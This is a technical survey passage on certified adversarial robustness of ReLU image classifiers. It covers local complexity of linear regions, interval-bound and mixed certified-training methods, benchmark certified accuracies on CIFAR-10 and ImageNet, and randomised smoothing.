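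Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure how densely the boundaries are packed around the data. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every unit's offset and compute the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume near each data point. The average over the data is the local complexity. If $h_i$ is the input of unit $i$ and $\varphi_\sigma$ the density of the noise, it is approximately

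$$\mathrm{LC}\ \approx\ \sum_i\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla h_i(x)\|_2\ \varphi_\sigma(h_i(x))\,\big],$$

where each term counts only if the unit can affect the output at $x$ through a chain of active units. The distance to a unit's boundary, $|h_i|/\|\nabla h_i\|_2$, uses the same two quantities. The region distance takes the minimum over the units, whereas the local complexity is a sum, so adding units that behave like the existing ones increases it in proportion.

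Unlike the region distance, local complexity depends on the scale of the weights, so a lower value doesn't always mean larger regions. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, local complexity is 0.022 at $x=(1,1)$ with $\sigma=1$. Doubling the hidden weights and offsets and halving the output weights leaves every boundary and score unchanged but reduces local complexity to $6\times10^{-8}$.

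Patel and Montúfar link the density of regions to robustness. First, they prove that the local complexity, apart from correction terms, is at least a constant times the average slope of the network's output over the data. The constant shrinks if the later layers are steep, so a low density guarantees a small average slope only if those layers are not too steep. Second, they prove for networks with a single input that a small enough average slope rules out adversarial examples near a point with a given score margin. They prove no such result for images, where the average slope can be small even if the slope is steep in the direction an attacker chooses.

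Patel and Montúfar's experiments support the link but do not prove it. They trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, the local complexity and the average slope fell and the network became more robust to attacks. Humayun and colleagues had already observed that at this stage there are fewer regions near the data and the region boundaries gather around the decision boundary. Patel and Montúfar also found that stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, usually lowers the local complexity. They caution that local complexity and average slope don't always move together.

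Training for robustness has a similar effect, even when the loss has no term for the linear regions. Mao and colleagues sampled 50 perturbations of each MNIST image and measured the share of ReLUs that switched on or off. Adversarial and certified training both greatly reduced this share compared with plain training, certified training most of all. At $\epsilon=0.1$, about a third as many ReLUs switched after training with interval bounds as after a strong form of adversarial training. Training at a larger $\epsilon$ did not always reduce the share further.

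This is still far from what the region certificate requires. Even if only 1% of the ReLUs in CNN7 are unstable, about 2,300 boundaries cross the ball around the image, and one is enough to make $d_B$ smaller than $\epsilon$. The problem already appears in the small convolutional networks, where the certificate almost never gives an exact radius. Modern verifiers can handle many unstable ReLUs, and the training methods that followed MMR rely on this.

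### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. In the two-unit network with 4 added to score A, an $l_\infty$ perturbation of size 0.4 keeps the first unit's input between 2.2 and 7.8 and the second's between 0.2 and 5.8. Score A is therefore at least 6.2 and score B at most 5.8, so class A leads by at least 0.4. The true minimum lead is 2.8. IBP's bound is lower because it combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, although no single perturbation produces both.

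IBP needs only two numbers per unit, or about 460,000 numbers for an image in CNN7. The training loss is the cross-entropy at the worst scores the intervals allow. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced this form of IBP training, had to raise $\epsilon$ gradually from zero and shift weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss to keep training stable. Shi and colleagues later shortened the schedule with smaller initial weights, an extra regulariser and batch normalisation.

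Tighter relaxations give better bounds for a fixed network, but training with them often produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that the loss computed from tighter bounds is less smooth, can jump when the weights change slightly, and is harder to minimise.

CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers, then bounds the class scores more tightly with linear functions of the input, as in the verifier CROWN. In the example, neither ReLU switches, so the linear bound gives the exact lead of 2.8. Computing linear bounds only for the output keeps the amount of computation manageable, and training can gradually shift from these bounds to pure intervals. The method also runs on residual networks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies it to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a target radius of 8/255.

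### Bounding only part of the perturbation set

Interval bounds become very loose when the ball is large or the network deep. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, therefore computes them on only a small box inside the ball. It first uses PGD to search for the perturbation with the highest loss, then places the box around that point. In the example, PGD would find the corner $(1.4,\,0.6)$. On a box that includes this corner and has a tenth of the ball's radius, IBP gives a lead of 2.56, much closer to the true 2.8 than the 0.4 from the full ball. Since the box leaves out most of the ball, a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust over the whole ball, and a separate verifier has to certify it afterwards.

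MTL-IBP keeps the full ball but mixes two losses:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PGD}} .$$

The IBP loss overestimates the worst case and the PGD loss underestimates it, so a suitable mixture can approximate it closely. On CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used $\alpha=0.5$ for perturbations of size 8/255 and $\alpha=0.004$ for 2/255, where the method is almost pure adversarial training. TAPS combines the same two errors by using intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.

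Another method, IBP-R, closely resembles MMR+AT. It adds a penalty to adversarial training that is proportional to the area of the triangle around each unstable ReLU, and so to $u|l|$, the same product of bounds as in the RS loss. For a first-layer unit, the penalty pushes the boundary away from the image until it is $\epsilon$ away, much as MMR's region term stops at its threshold. Unlike MMR, IBP-R uses intervals instead of exact slopes, so it runs on CNN7.

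De Palma's own method transfers features from an adversarially trained teacher to a certifiable student with the same architecture. The student trains on a mixture of PGD and interval bounds, with an extra term that pulls the values in its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the transfer raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. The teacher's features helped even though the verifier certified the teacher on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

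### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports a certified accuracy of up to 64.5% for perturbations of size 2/255, achieved with MTL-IBP. The certified error of MMR+AT in 2019 corresponds to a certified accuracy of 45.8%. The two results used different networks, verifiers and test images.

| Training | Network | Verifier and time limit | Test images | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
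|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR+AT | small convolutional | KW and MIP, 120 s | first 1,000 | 64.6 | 45.8 |
| IBP-R | CNN7 | OVAL, 600 s | 10,000 | 79.6 | 60.8 |
| De Palma's distillation | CNN7 | OVAL, 600 s | 10,000 | 81.6 | 64.4 |
| MTL-IBP | CNN7 | $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, 1,000 s | test set | 79.9 | 64.5 |

A better verifier could close only a third of the 18.7-point gap. Attacks on the MMR+AT network succeeded on 47.9% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 52.1%. Apart from sampling error, the other 12.4 points come from the network itself. Architecture surely accounts for some of those points, since plain training reaches 75.4% clean accuracy on the small network and 91.3% on CNN7.

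The remaining difference may not come from the training method alone. Neither the benchmark by Mao and colleagues nor the one in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* includes MMR, and De Palma cites it as an early geometric regulariser without retesting it. The figures therefore don't show how well MMR would do on CNN7 with a modern verifier. The result for IBP-R suggests that adversarial training with a penalty on nearby ReLU boundaries can work on this network if the penalty takes little enough computation.

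The recent figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the test set. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* used a separate validation set instead, and every method then had a worse trade-off between clean and certified accuracy at 2/255. Certifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at this perturbation size took 1,311 hours of computation with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which settings gave the best trade-offs.

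### Larger perturbations and larger images

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely improved since 2021 at a perturbation size of 8/255. IBP with the improvements by Shi and colleagues certified 35.0% of the test images that year, and MTL-IBP has the best result in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, at 35.4%. Better verifiers can't raise that figure much, because attacks already reduce the MTL-IBP network's accuracy to 36.0%. Its clean accuracy is 54.3%, compared with 78.7% for ordinary adversarial training at the same perturbation size.

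De Palma reports that IBP-R has a much worse trade-off than the other methods at 8/255, and left it out of the distillation experiments for perturbations of that size. This is a bad sign for regularisers that push ReLU boundaries away, but only indirect evidence about MMR, which Croce and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-10 beyond 2/255. Networks with a bounded slope do better at 8/255 than ReLU networks trained on relaxations, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at that perturbation size.

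The largest dataset in these $l_\infty$ experiments is a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. De Palma's method certified 14.1% of the 50,000 validation images at 1/255, with a clean accuracy of 28.6%. Training took about four days on one GPU and verification about twelve. For full-size ImageNet images, deterministic certificates exist for 1-Lipschitz networks, but in the $l_2$ norm.

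### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over copies of an image with added Gaussian noise, avoids analysing the layers altogether. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, whatever the network does with them, so the vote shares can't change much either. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ a statistical lower bound on the winning class's share, the vote is stable up to an $l_2$ radius of

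$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $p$ is below one half, the method abstains. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network's prediction, and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples.

The number of samples limits the certified radius. For CIFAR-10, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses a $\sigma$ of 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies and an allowed error probability of 0.001. Even if the network assigns all the copies to the same class, $p$ is only 0.9993 and the certified radius is only 0.80.

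Randomized smoothing scales to large networks because it only needs to run them. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used it to certify 56.1% of ImageNet images as correct at an $l_2$ radius of 0.14, with 2,000 forward passes per image. They cite 35.0% at the same radius for a deterministic certificate, which needs only one forward pass per image but was evaluated on a different architecture. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 samples per image for a ResNet-50, or five million forward passes for its 500 ImageNet test images.

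To reduce this computation, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a rule that needs one noisy copy of the input, plus 50 more to choose the class. They calibrate the rule so that, on average, it approves a prediction changed by an attacker for at most 5% of all future inputs. This guarantee applies to the error rate over many inputs, so it can't prove that any particular prediction is safe.

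The radius of 0.14 shrinks to about 0.09/255 against $l_\infty$ attacks on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is less than a tenth of the radius De Palma certified on the reduced images.
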